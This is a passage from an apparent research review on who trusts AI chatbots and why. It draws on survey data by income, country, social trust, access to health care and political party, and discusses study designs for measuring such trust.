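Inouzhe Valdes warns that errors in self-reported use could distort the result if they were more common among low scorers. This is a realistic worry on a site where people earn money by finishing surveys quickly. Anyone who clicked at random would fail the quiz and appear to have used several obscure AI tools, and a few dozen such people could produce much of the pattern.

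Knowledge of AI is different from education or income, and the evidence doesn't show that poorer or less educated people are keener on chatbots because they know less about AI. Lower-income Americans have heard less about chatbots and use them less. They may be less likely to come across a chatbot but more impressed when they do.

Knowing little about AI may also affect how people come to trust it. *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) describes a national US survey by Zhang and Sreepada. In the survey, people who were more emotionally attached to AI tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more for information. Both links were stronger among people with low AI literacy. If that is right, the trust of people who know less about AI depends more on how a chatbot makes them feel, which is a poor guide to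 whether it is right about their medication.

### Access

Suppose a cleaner without health insurance has had a cough for six weeks. She can pay for a clinic visit, wait, or ask a chatbot for free. If she asks the chatbot, a survey will count her as a user, but she may have chosen it only because it didn't cost anything.

A substantial minority of poorer people who use AI for health do so because they can't afford care. In KFF's February and March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, compared with 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. One in four of that lower-income group cited the lack of a regular provider. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a wider income gap in a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among people who had recently used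 AI for health, 32% of those with household incomes under $24,000 had done so because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

KFF found that 32% of lower-income people who use AI for health named cost as a major reason. That figure could easily be off by eight or ten points, because KFF interviewed only 458 AI health users of all incomes. The most common reason among all users was wanting a quick answer. If about three in ten lower-income adults use AI for health, and a third of them do so largely because of cost, then cost is a major reason for roughly one in ten lower-income adults.

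The evidence is mixed on whether uninsured Americans use AI for health more than insured ones. Pasquini and colleagues found that 32% of uninsured Americans got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 21% of insured ones, and that a difference remained after they accounted for age, income and other factors. KFF found no difference in the use of AI for physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had used it for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. KFF's sample was much smaller, and uninsured people tend to be young, which by itself makes them more likely to use AI.

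Access can explain why people use AI even when they don't trust it. In the Gallup survey, 33% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days trusted the information (4% strongly), 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. Even so, 14% of these users said that AI's advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider. KFF's figure of 69% trust among users is higher mainly because KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust, while Gallup let people choose a neutral answer.

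For some people with low incomes, the alternative to a chatbot is social media rather than a doctor. KFF's May poll found that 40% of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less used social media for health information at least monthly. Among these social media users, a quarter of those with incomes below $40,000 said a major reason was that they lacked a provider, compared with 6% of those with incomes of $90,000 or more. For people whose other option is a stranger's video, a chatbot may well be better.

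All of this evidence is about health. The same reasoning applies to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, but the quality of the alternatives is different, and a wrong answer can make the tenant miss a court deadline with no chance to correct the mistake. Health polls are weak evidence of how much people in that position rely on chatbots.

### Richer and poorer countries

People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones, and more optimistic about its benefits, according to Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025). This is the reverse of the pattern for AI use within the United States. The finding comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The survey began in November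 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, more than half of whom were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

Attitudes toward AI can differ widely between countries. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the polling company Ipsos asked 19,504 people in 28 countries whether they agreed with statements about AI products, such as that these products made their lives easier. Tully and colleagues averaged agreement with four of the statements and found that it ranged from 37% in the least receptive country to 80% in the most receptive. The average measures optimism as well as trust, since one statement is about trusting companies that use AI and another is about how much AI will change daily life.

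Tully and colleagues found that countries with more AI expertise were less receptive to AI, even after controlling for life expectancy, schooling and income. Each extra year of schooling was also independently associated with receptivity about four points lower. Yet within the United States, college graduates are nearly twice as likely as people with a high school education or less to use chatbots for health.

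Average trust in AI can be higher in poorer countries even if better-off people trust it more within each country. Suppose 35% of poorer people and 45% of better-off people trust AI in a rich country, while 60% and 70% do in a poor country. If each group is half of its country's population, average trust is 40% in the rich country and 65% in the poor one. Concluding from these averages that poorer individuals trust AI more is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

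Some causes of trust in AI affect a whole country at once, which is why average trust can differ so much between countries. Where incomes have risen quickly with new technology, taxi drivers and taxi company owners alike may expect AI to continue the trend. News coverage, confidence in the government and a shortage of doctors also affect both rich and poor people, though perhaps not equally. Knowing about these causes isn't enough to work out whether the driver or the owner trusts AI more.

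Ipsos polled only adults who were online. Almost everyone in rich countries is online, but in poorer countries people with internet access tend to be wealthier, more urban and better educated than those without it. The high trust recorded in poorer countries may therefore partly reflect the views of their better-off citizens.

The country comparisons also disagree about knowledge. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found that people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones, while Tully and colleagues found the least expertise in the most receptive countries. The conflict probably comes from how the studies measured knowledge. The Melbourne survey relied on self-reports. Tully and colleagues' index combined job titles, programming activity and coursework, so it reflects a country's specialists more than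 what an ordinary resident knows. Neither shows whether the average person in India understands chatbots better or worse than the average person in France.

### What is known about low-income people's trust

The best direct evidence on low-income Americans' trust in chatbots' answers is that 20% of those who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, about the same share as among richer users. Lower-income people rated other sources less highly than richer people did. Pasquini and colleagues found that 58% of lower-income people who got information from doctors and other health care providers called it highly accurate, compared with 74% of upper-income people. For major health websites, the shares were 39% and 62%. The gap between health care providers and chatbots was therefore 38 points among lower-income people and 55 points among upper-income people. When a chatbot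 and a doctor disagree, a poorer patient may be less inclined than a richer one to side with the doctor, even if both trust the chatbot equally.

These figures leave out most low-income adults because only users rated the answers. Non-users probably trust chatbots much less, and they are more common among the poor. Pew found that 28% of lower-income and 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health. If KFF's trust figures, 69% for users and 18% for non-users, held at every income, roughly 32% of all lower-income adults and 42% of upper-income adults would trust AI on health. A national poll would then show richer people trusting AI more, even though users trusted it equally at every income.

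We don't know whether that assumption is right, since KFF published its trust figures by use and not by income. Low-income non-users might be more open to chatbots than richer non-users, who have had more chances to try one and have turned them down. Or they might be warier, if bad experiences with insurers and public agencies have led them to expect little from automated systems.

How trust differs by income and education is just as unclear on other subjects. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found modest or no differences by either when they asked whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, but the question was about other people's use. Low-income users' trust in answers about debt, benefits or voting could differ from their trust on health, because they would otherwise ask different people.

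None of these polls measured reliance. A low-income user who can't get a second opinion might follow a chatbot's advice more closely than a richer user who trusts it equally but can call a doctor. Researchers could test part of this by showing the same answers to people of different incomes and comparing their weight of advice. They would also need to record what people do when they can't afford a doctor.

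## Whether trust in people and institutions carries over to AI

Silver and colleagues found that about one in five American adults with household incomes under $30,000 say most people can be trusted, compared with half of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. Trust in chatbots doesn't follow this pattern, at least on health, where lower- and upper-income users were about equally likely to call the answers highly accurate. Trust in people could still help predict who trusts a chatbot.

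### Who trusts other people

The gap by education is nearly as wide as the one by income. Among Americans with at least a master's degree, 52% say most people can be trusted, compared with 44% of those with a bachelor's degree and about a quarter of those with a high school education or less. By race and ethnicity, the share is 40% for White, 38% for Asian, 23% for Hispanic and 21% for Black Americans. The racial gap remains among people with more education or higher incomes. Among college graduates, 53% of White and 28% of Black Americans trust most people, and the gap is almost as large among those with household incomes of $100,000 or more.

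People learn to trust partly from how others have treated them. Losing a job or facing discrimination can reduce trust, and some groups experience these more often than others. Silver and colleagues point out that distrust can also be a rational response to a life full of hardship. Neighbourhoods seem to matter too. Among otherwise similar people, those who live among many college graduates are about 7 percentage points more likely to trust most people than those who live among few.

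Americans who trust other people are more likely to trust what friends, family and acquaintances tell them. Less trusting Americans also have less confidence in news organizations and the police. Wariness this broad might well extend to chatbots.

### The radius of trust

Martin trusts his brother-in-law and the members of his church. Asked the standard survey question of whether most people can be trusted, he might say yes if he thinks of his town and no if he thinks of the whole country. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011), Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel estimated how wide a circle "most people" covers for respondents in different countries, which is called the radius of trust.

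They used the World Values Survey in 51 countries. Respondents had answered the standard question and rated their trust in the six groups that Newton and Zmerli also studied. The researchers combined the ratings of family, neighbours and personal acquaintances into a score for in-group trust, and the ratings of people met for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality into a score for out-group trust.

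Then they estimated, within each country, how strongly each score predicted the answer to the standard question. Suppose that in one country, people who trust strangers and foreigners usually say that most people can be trusted, while trust in neighbours makes no difference. Respondents there must have outsiders in mind, so the radius is wide. If trust in family and neighbours predicts the answer better, many respondents are thinking of their own circle, and the radius is narrow.

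In 41 of the 51 countries, respondents took "most people" to mean mainly outsiders. People in rich countries had a wider group in mind, while those in Confucian countries such as China had a much narrower one. Some countries' rankings changed a lot once the researchers adjusted for this, because a high share of people saying that most people can be trusted means less if they are thinking of their neighbours.

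A chatbot is an outsider to almost everyone who starts using one, so if people who trust others also trust machines, out-group trust should predict trust in AI better than in-group trust does. The standard survey question about trust measures out-group trust fairly well in the United States but less well in China, so a study using it in both countries could find different results even if people behaved the same way.

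### Three accounts and their predictions

Trust in people and institutions could affect trust in a chatbot in at least three ways.

In the carry-over account, some people are more trusting than others, and they extend that trust to machines. This fits Computers Are Social Actors, an established theory in psychology that people treat computers much as they treat each other. The account predicts that people who trust other people more will also trust AI more.

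According to the substitution account, people who distrust other people or experts prefer a machine because it seems impartial and seems to have nothing to gain. If so, trust in AI should be highest among these people, especially where human sources look biased or corrupt.

In the inheritance account, people judge a chatbot by whoever runs it. Martin objected to the flu advice on these grounds. The account predicts that the more people trust a company or government, the more they will trust its chatbot, and that they would trust the same answer more under one owner than under another.

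Carry-over could describe some people and substitution others. If each described half the population, the two patterns could cancel out and leave no overall correlation between trust in people and trust in AI.

### Evidence for carry-over

Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, provide the most direct test. They asked people in China and the United States how much they trusted AI, people close to them, people of intermediate closeness, and distant others, mainly strangers. Trust in AI correlated weakly but positively with trust in each group of people. In both countries, people on average trusted AI less than those close to them but more than strangers.

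A weak correlation makes little practical difference. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, about 56% of people with above-average trust in others would also have above-average trust in AI, compared with 44% of everyone else. A 30-point gap in social trust between rich and poor would then produce a gap of only about four points in trust in AI, and the health polls were too small to detect a gap of that size. So trust in people could carry over weakly to AI even though the polls found a flat pattern by income. Some of the correlation may come from how people fill in questionnaires, since people who give strangers high ratings may give everything high ratings.

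An earlier study, *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* (Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues, 2023), found a correlation close to zero between trust in people and trust in AI among 90 young men in China. Eight items from a personality test measured trust in people. For AI, the men rated the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" from 0 to 10, and also rated a self-driving car, voice assistants and several robots. In brain scans, trust in people was related to the density of grey matter in some regions, but trust in AI was not.

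With only 90 people, though, a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction could easily produce a result near zero, so the study doesn't really conflict with the one by Zhang and colleagues. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) report in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* that a later study by Montag, Becker and Li (2024) found a small to moderate overlap between the two kinds of trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, also concludes that people inclined to trust strangers tend to expect good things from technology.

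Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment suggests that trust in people may carry over less to AI than to other scientific advances. They had 1,491 American adults read about either AI advances or other scientific advances, then rate how much they trusted each one. Among people who read about ordinary medical science, those who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust in others, trusted the advance more by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). Among people who read about medical AI, agreeable people trusted the advance no more than anyone else did. The results for dating technology were similar but less certain. Agreeableness also covers kindness and modesty, so this is an indirect test of whether trust in people carries over.

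Researchers could settle much of this by adding questions to a national poll. They would ask the standard question of whether most people can be trusted, then how much respondents trust each of the six groups in the World Values Survey, and how often they trust a chatbot's answers on a specific topic. The answers about the six groups would show whether trust in chatbots is linked to trust in outsiders or to trust in general.

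### Evidence for substitution

Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which people with low trust in others were more likely to trust AI, because they saw it as objective and accurate. They also cite a comparison of countries in which people from less corrupt places preferred human decision-makers, while people from more corrupt ones showed a greater preference for algorithms. Someone who has to bribe an official for a building permit has good reason to want software to decide instead. That reason applies less to advice, since the official still decides on the permit even if a chatbot explains the rules.

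American polls disagree about whether people trust AI more than the government. In a November 2025 survey of 1,501 adults by the firm Proof Strategies, reported in Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*, 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information and 31% trusted information from the US government. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026*, a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August 2026, 9% said verification by an AI bot would make them likely to consider information factual. That was the lowest share for any feature offered, compared with 17% for verification by the media and 19% for verification by federal agencies.

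Both results can be right. People may think a chatbot is a good way to find information but not treat its approval as proof. Ruth might ask one what time her father's pharmacy closes and still want to hear from the health department whether a vaccine is safe.

Neither poll tests substitution, because an average ranking doesn't show whether the people who distrust the government are the ones who trust AI. Those who distrust the government could also distrust everything else. The conditions for substitution do exist. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust information from federal agencies fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, the largest drop among 15 sources. AP-NORC found that over the same period, trust in federal information fell from 26% to 16% for health care and from 22% to 13% for elections and politics. Chatbot use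 grew over those two years, but that doesn't show that people who stopped trusting official information turned to chatbots.

Pollsters could test whether people turn to chatbots when they lose trust in institutions by asking where they go first to check a government claim, and whether they think a chatbot is more or less likely than a human expert to have a hidden agenda. If they do, people who have lost trust in federal agencies should name chatbots more often than people with similar habits who haven't.

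### Conspiracy believers and a balanced chatbot

People who believe in conspiracy theories should be likely to substitute AI for mainstream media, since they tend to think those media push an agenda. Shreya Dubey, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and four colleagues built a news chatbot called Infobot to see whether such people would accept a machine more readily. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two studies.

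The chatbot Infobot offered eight headlines about climate change, four reflecting mainstream science and four arguing against climate action or calling climate change a hoax. Users clicked on headlines to read short summaries, and the software recorded what they chose and how long they spent on it. In the first study, 177 Americans read at least four summaries each. The 84 people with strong general conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than the 93 with weak ones did, and were more eager to use such a tool again.

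The two groups in that study hardly differed in their beliefs about global warming, so the researchers ran another study that selected people by their views on climate change specifically. It was very small, with 23 strong believers in climate conspiracies and 35 weak believers. The strong believers again trusted the chatbot more.

This looks like support for substitution, but Infobot also presented conspiracy believers' side of the argument on equal terms, which newspapers rarely do. They may have liked the selection of articles rather than the chatbot itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show some people the same eight headlines under a newspaper's name, and others a chatbot with only the mainstream ones. If people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the newspaper version just as much, the chatbot itself would have added nothing to their trust.

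Trusting Infobot also didn't mean giving its contents equal attention. In the first study, both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent much less time reading the mainstream ones. In Nguyen's terms, the chatbot may have got them out of a bubble but not an echo chamber. Dubey warns that because scientists don't seriously dispute climate change, a chatbot that wins trust by giving both sides equal space may make misinformation look respectable.

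### Evidence for inheritance

Few people would trust chatbots' answers if they judged them only by the companies behind them. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured Americans' net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) in different people and institutions to use AI responsibly. Net trust was positive for respondents themselves and for their family and friends, but −14 for AI companies and even lower for the federal government.

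Individual executives are no more trusted. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a CNBC poll that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Of nine executives, Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at only 35%. For OpenAI's Sam Altman, 69% chose "don't trust". Yet adults under 30 are the Americans most likely to use chatbots.

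The British figures show a similar mismatch. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people there are not fans of the AI giants, although YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds far less favourable attitudes towards tobacco and gambling firms. Yet most people in the UK survey by Enock and Margetts trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services. The samples differ, but people can dislike a company and still trust what it makes. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) also reports that people trust AI's makers even less than they trust AI.

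All this counts against the strong claim that people cannot trust a chatbot more than they trust its owner. A weaker link could still exist, with the people who most distrust an AI company also trusting its chatbot least. Fink-Hafner and Kaišić (2025) offer some support for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Trust*. They reviewed the research and concluded that confidence in safeguards such as regulation makes people trust AI more, but they also found a lack of systematic research on how trust in AI relates to political trust.

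Trust in AI brands also moves in different directions, which suggests that people don't judge all AI alike. Morning Consult found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over a year. Elon Musk's company xAI lost the most, 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained six. The owners' reputations could explain the difference, but so could product quality or news about each chatbot.

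In an experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri found little difference between advice labelled as coming from a personal assistant and advice labelled as coming from a company, but the company was fictional, so participants had no prior distrust of it.

The US government created a more realistic test on 29 September 2026, when it launched a chatbot on America.gov to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that the chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources and that Google is the technology partner. At first the chatbot contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, and some people suspected the administration of interfering, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from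 debunking Trump* (2026).

Even if trust carries over to AI, we can't predict how people will regard this chatbot without knowing whose reputation counts. People could carry over the low trust in federal information, the rising trust in Gemini or their opinion of the president. Ownership alone therefore gives them several reasons to believe or doubt the chatbot, even before considering how its perceived politics affects trust.

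Pollsters have started to ask about both government and corporate owners of AI. In *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), a daily poll question dated 5 October, YouGov asked Americans about a chatbot run by the federal government that answers questions about government services. In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), it asked on 13 November about the leaders of major AI companies.

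Neither question can show by itself whether trust carries over to AI. Someone who answers "not at all" to the question about a government chatbot may dislike chatbots, the federal government or the current administration. A better version of that question would randomly split respondents into three equal groups and ask one about a chatbot run by the federal government, one about a chatbot run by Google and one about a chatbot run by a public library, with the same wording otherwise. Differences between the groups would measure how much it matters who runs the chatbot. The question about leaders would become useful if the same people also rated answers from each leader's chatbot.

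### A chatbot that remembers its user

A chatbot can stop being an outsider. Suppose Ruth has talked to one about her father for a year, and it remembers his medicines, his fear of hospitals and her quarrel with her sister about his care. Her trust in it would be closer to particularized trust, or to the strategic trust she has in her plumber, than to trust in a stranger.

Zhang and colleagues review some studies in which people see chatbots as friends, relatives or romantic partners, and others in which people see robots as strangers or tools. Their own ranking puts AI between strangers and close others, but it is based on what people think of AI in general. People could have much more trust in a chatbot they talk to every night.

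The most relevant evidence is an experiment, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which participants trusted unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers about equally but trusted a familiar human more than a familiar algorithm. Familiarity therefore seems to build more trust in people than in algorithms. That may not hold for chatbots designed to be friendly, which seem much more like people than a forecasting algorithm does.

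Most people don't want a chatbot's help with their personal lives. In the UK survey, people trusted chatbots least on personal relationships. In Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment, people distrusted AI most when they read about companion chatbots such as Replika. But these are mostly the opinions of people who don't have an AI companion, so they are weak evidence about the minority who do. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites research suggesting that lonely people may trust AI less.

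Researchers can compare trust in human and AI friends by using the same scale for both. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants rated a human conversation partner and a language model called "Jairam" on statements about whether each partner would keep promises and whether participants could count on them. Because the study used deception, its ratings of Jairam can't show how people regard a companion they know to be a machine.

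Giving the scale to regular users of companion chatbots would be a better test of particularized trust. Some items would need rewriting, such as the one that asks whether the partner would turn up to a planned meeting. Users could rate their chatbot, a close friend, a neighbour and a stranger, and say whether they would still trust the chatbot if another company bought it. Someone who trusts the chatbot as an individual might say yes, while someone who trusts the company should hesitate. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists a questionnaire by Rafikova and Voronin (2026) that scores attachment to a chatbot separately from the credibility of the institution behind it, so researchers could measure both in one survey.

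### Whether AI changes trust between people

AI could also affect how much people trust each other. Someone who suspects that any email, review or photograph might be machine-made may become warier of strangers. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a neighbour loses one of the small exchanges that build trust between neighbours. These are plausible guesses that researchers have hardly tested.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* measures trust in scientific advances, not trust between people. In March and April 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani randomly assigned members of a probability panel to read three short articles, either about AI (744 people) or about other science (747 people). After each article, people rated the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided" from 1 to 5. They also rated how well they understood the advance, how much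 it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and excited it made them.

| Subject | AI article | Non-AI article | How much lower trust was for AI | Share of the gap explained by the four other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations | 46% |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations | 90% |
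| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The role of brain chemicals in romantic love | 1.22 standard deviations | 64% |

People trusted the AI advance less in all three subjects. Of the four ratings, fear mattered most for language, lack of excitement for medicine, and doubts about the benefit to society for dating. People gave all the ratings after reading the same article, so someone who already distrusted AI may have reported more fear because of that distrust. These results therefore don't prove that fear or excitement caused the difference in trust.

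The size of the gap also depends on how similar the two articles in each comparison were. Trusting a finding about brain chemistry means believing it, while trusting Replika could mean believing that people should have chatbot partners. The gap was largest where the articles differed most, and smallest in medicine, where both described a tool against cancer. The experiment is good evidence that Americans view AI less favourably than other science, but in language and dating it probably overstates how much of the gap is due to AI itself. In Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that better communication about AI's benefits could narrow the gap.

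Researchers could use the same design to test trust between people by changing the last question. Participants would instead answer the standard question and rate their trust in the six groups, from family to people of another nationality. If trust in strangers fell but trust in family didn't, that would suggest that news about AI shrinks the radius of trust. One article may not be enough to change an attitude that Uslaner thinks people learn from their parents, so a null result wouldn't rule out a slow effect from years of using AI.

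A panel that surveys the same people for years could detect slow effects. Silver and colleagues asked one such panel the standard trust question in 2020 and 2025. If pollsters also recorded how much each person used chatbots, they could see whether heavy users lost trust more often than similar people who didn't use them. With 2,000 people in each group, they could reliably detect a difference of about three percentage points.

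## How trust in chatbots differs between political groups

American Democrats are about twice as likely as Republicans to trust newspapers, television and radio for political information. Trust in chatbots has so far been similar in both parties, at only about one in ten people. A few years ago Republicans worried about AI itself more than Democrats did, but in polls from 2026 Democrats worry more.

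### Trust and use by party

The figures on trust by party come from an October 2025 survey of 2,954 adults by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis. The 12% figure for trust in chatbots quoted earlier comes from the same survey. For each party, Shin reports how many people got political information from three kinds of source in the past week, and how many trusted each kind at least most of the time.

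| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used traditional media | 81% | 59% | 73% |
| Used social media | 79% | 73% | 72% |
| Used chatbots | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust traditional media | more than half | about a quarter | about a quarter |
| Trust social media | about a fifth | about a fifth | about a fifth |
| Trust chatbots | about a tenth | about a tenth | about a tenth |

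The three-point difference between Republicans and Democrats in chatbot use could easily be due to chance. They differ more over traditional media, and the gap is wider in trust than in use. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans had used it that week, though only about a quarter trusted it.

Chatbot use and trust vary more by age than by party. Among adults under 30, 27% had got political information from a chatbot in the past week and 17% trusted chatbots for it, compared with 11% and 6% of those aged 65 and over.

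Most people who got political information from a chatbot seem to have been asking about something else. Shin asked the 682 people who had got such information what they had used chatbots for that week. The most common answers were learning new skills (46%), checking current events (44%), personal advice (41%) and help with work or school (38%). Only 33% had set out to find information about politics. Roughly two in ten adults got political information from a chatbot, so about 7% of all adults had gone looking for it there.

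### Why equal distrust isn't agreement

If a tenth of each party trusts chatbots on politics, the parties agree mostly in not trusting them. A chatbot could settle a dispute between the parties about, say, whether crime rose last year if both considered chatbots reliable, but at this level of trust, most people on both sides could dismiss its answer.

Republicans and Democrats may also distrust chatbots for opposite reasons. A Republican might think that chatbots repeat the opinions of left-leaning engineers, while a Democrat might think that the companies want favours from the White House. Both would give a pollster the same answer, that they "almost never" trust chatbots. But if the companies changed their chatbots to please one of them, the other would trust chatbots even less.

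Low overall trust also limits how large the gap between parties can be. If trust averages 12% across two parties of equal size, the gap can be at most 24 points, and only if nobody in one party trusts chatbots. Rounding can hide a smaller gap. If 8% of one party and 12% of the other trusted chatbots, both figures would be "about one in ten", though people in the second party would be 50% more likely to trust them.

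Shin's cutoff could hide a difference too, because it groups people who trust chatbots some of the time with those who never do. In summer 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked people how much they trusted various sources for information about the government. Only 7% trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit, the lowest share for any of 15 sources, but another 22% trusted them a moderate amount. A party gap could exist within this middle group. In the UK survey by Enock and Margetts, which counted mild trust, people on the right were somewhat more likely than people on the left to trust chatbots.

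Even if Republicans and Democrats trust chatbots equally, they differ in how much they trust the media. Traditional media lead chatbots in trust by more than 40 points among Democrats, but by only about 15 among Republicans. AP-NORC found that 45% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats think media reporting is rarely or never based on facts. So when a chatbot contradicts a newspaper, a typical Republican has less reason than a typical Democrat to side with the newspaper. This difference could matter more than how much each party trusts chatbots, since people often ask a chatbot about something they have read elsewhere.

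### How party views of AI have moved

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans were more worried than Democrats in the early years. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, Republican concern had fallen to 50%, while Democratic concern, which was 31% in 2021, had risen to 51%. About one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned.

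The share of all U.S. adults concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 and 52% in Pew's 2026 update, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern is also growing among young adults.

Views of who should control AI have changed faster. As noted earlier, Democrats have lost confidence in the government to regulate AI since 2024 and Republicans have gained some, probably because the presidency changed hands. A March 2025 Pew survey that also covered foreign regulators makes that explanation more convincing. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so.

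Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, whereas the parties had not differed meaningfully in 2024. A change of president doesn't so easily explain this gap, because the companies were largely the same as in 2024. Democrats may have come to see them as allies of President Trump, since the heads of several of the largest technology firms attended his inauguration in January 2025.

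Two polls from September 2026 found wider gaps. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll that asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) covers how serious people think the risks of AI are. The table compares these results with Pew's figures from February.

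| View of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will have a negative effect on society over 20 years | 43% | 37% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in US companies | 65% | 53% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in US government regulation | 74% | 61% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Poses very serious risks | 53% | 29% | YouGov |

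The partisan gap is six points when people forecast AI's effect on society, and more than 20 when they judge its speed or its risks. Some of this difference may reflect a real change in opinion between February and September. But AI's speed is also a subject of political dispute. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Trump had pushed back against slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Republicans who agree with him on this have a reason to say the pace is about right that doesn't come to mind when they forecast the next 20 years.

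In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI.

Most Democrats and most Republicans in the September AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. About eight in ten adults overall said this of human control, and nearly as many said it of protecting workers. The parties differed more on competing with China, which mattered more to Republicans, and on limiting environmental harm, which mattered more to Democrats.

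Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In the Fox News poll, 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, leaving only 3% without a choice, so the question evidently pushed voters to pick a side. The AP-NORC poll is therefore the better guide to how people feel. Ortutay and Sanders report that even among committed partisans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

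### Conservatives and AI recommendations

In several consumer studies, conservatives were more receptive than liberals to AI recommendations of films, music and recipes. This appears to contradict the flat pattern across political groups in the Weidenbaum Center survey.

These recommendations differ from political advice in two ways that matter for trust. People who try a recommended recipe can judge it that evening, and nobody else can overrule them, but they may never find out whether a chatbot was right about the effect of a tax cut on wages. A claim about immigration also helps one political side, while an album recommendation helps neither, so people have a reason to ask who built the chatbot and what that company wants.

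Recommender systems work partly by predicting what people will like from what they liked before. Psychologists often argue that conservatives value the familiar more than liberals do. If so, conservatives could welcome such suggestions without rating AI's judgment any higher than liberals do. Political advice, however, is useful mainly when it gives people ideas they didn't already have, so a conservative who happily lets software choose a film may be as wary as anyone else when a chatbot describes a candidate's record.

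The consumer studies suggest that conservatives have no general aversion to AI. If they come to distrust chatbots on politics more than liberals do, the cause is more likely to be politics or particular chatbots than a dislike of advice from machines.

### Chatbots for news and elections

Gottfried and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to have ever used a chatbot (49% and 50%), though Democrats were more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots (49% against 39%).

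News remains a small part of that use. In the August 2026 survey that Haner reports, 3% of adults often got news from chatbots, 12% sometimes did and 20% rarely did. The remaining 65% never did, down from 75% a year earlier.

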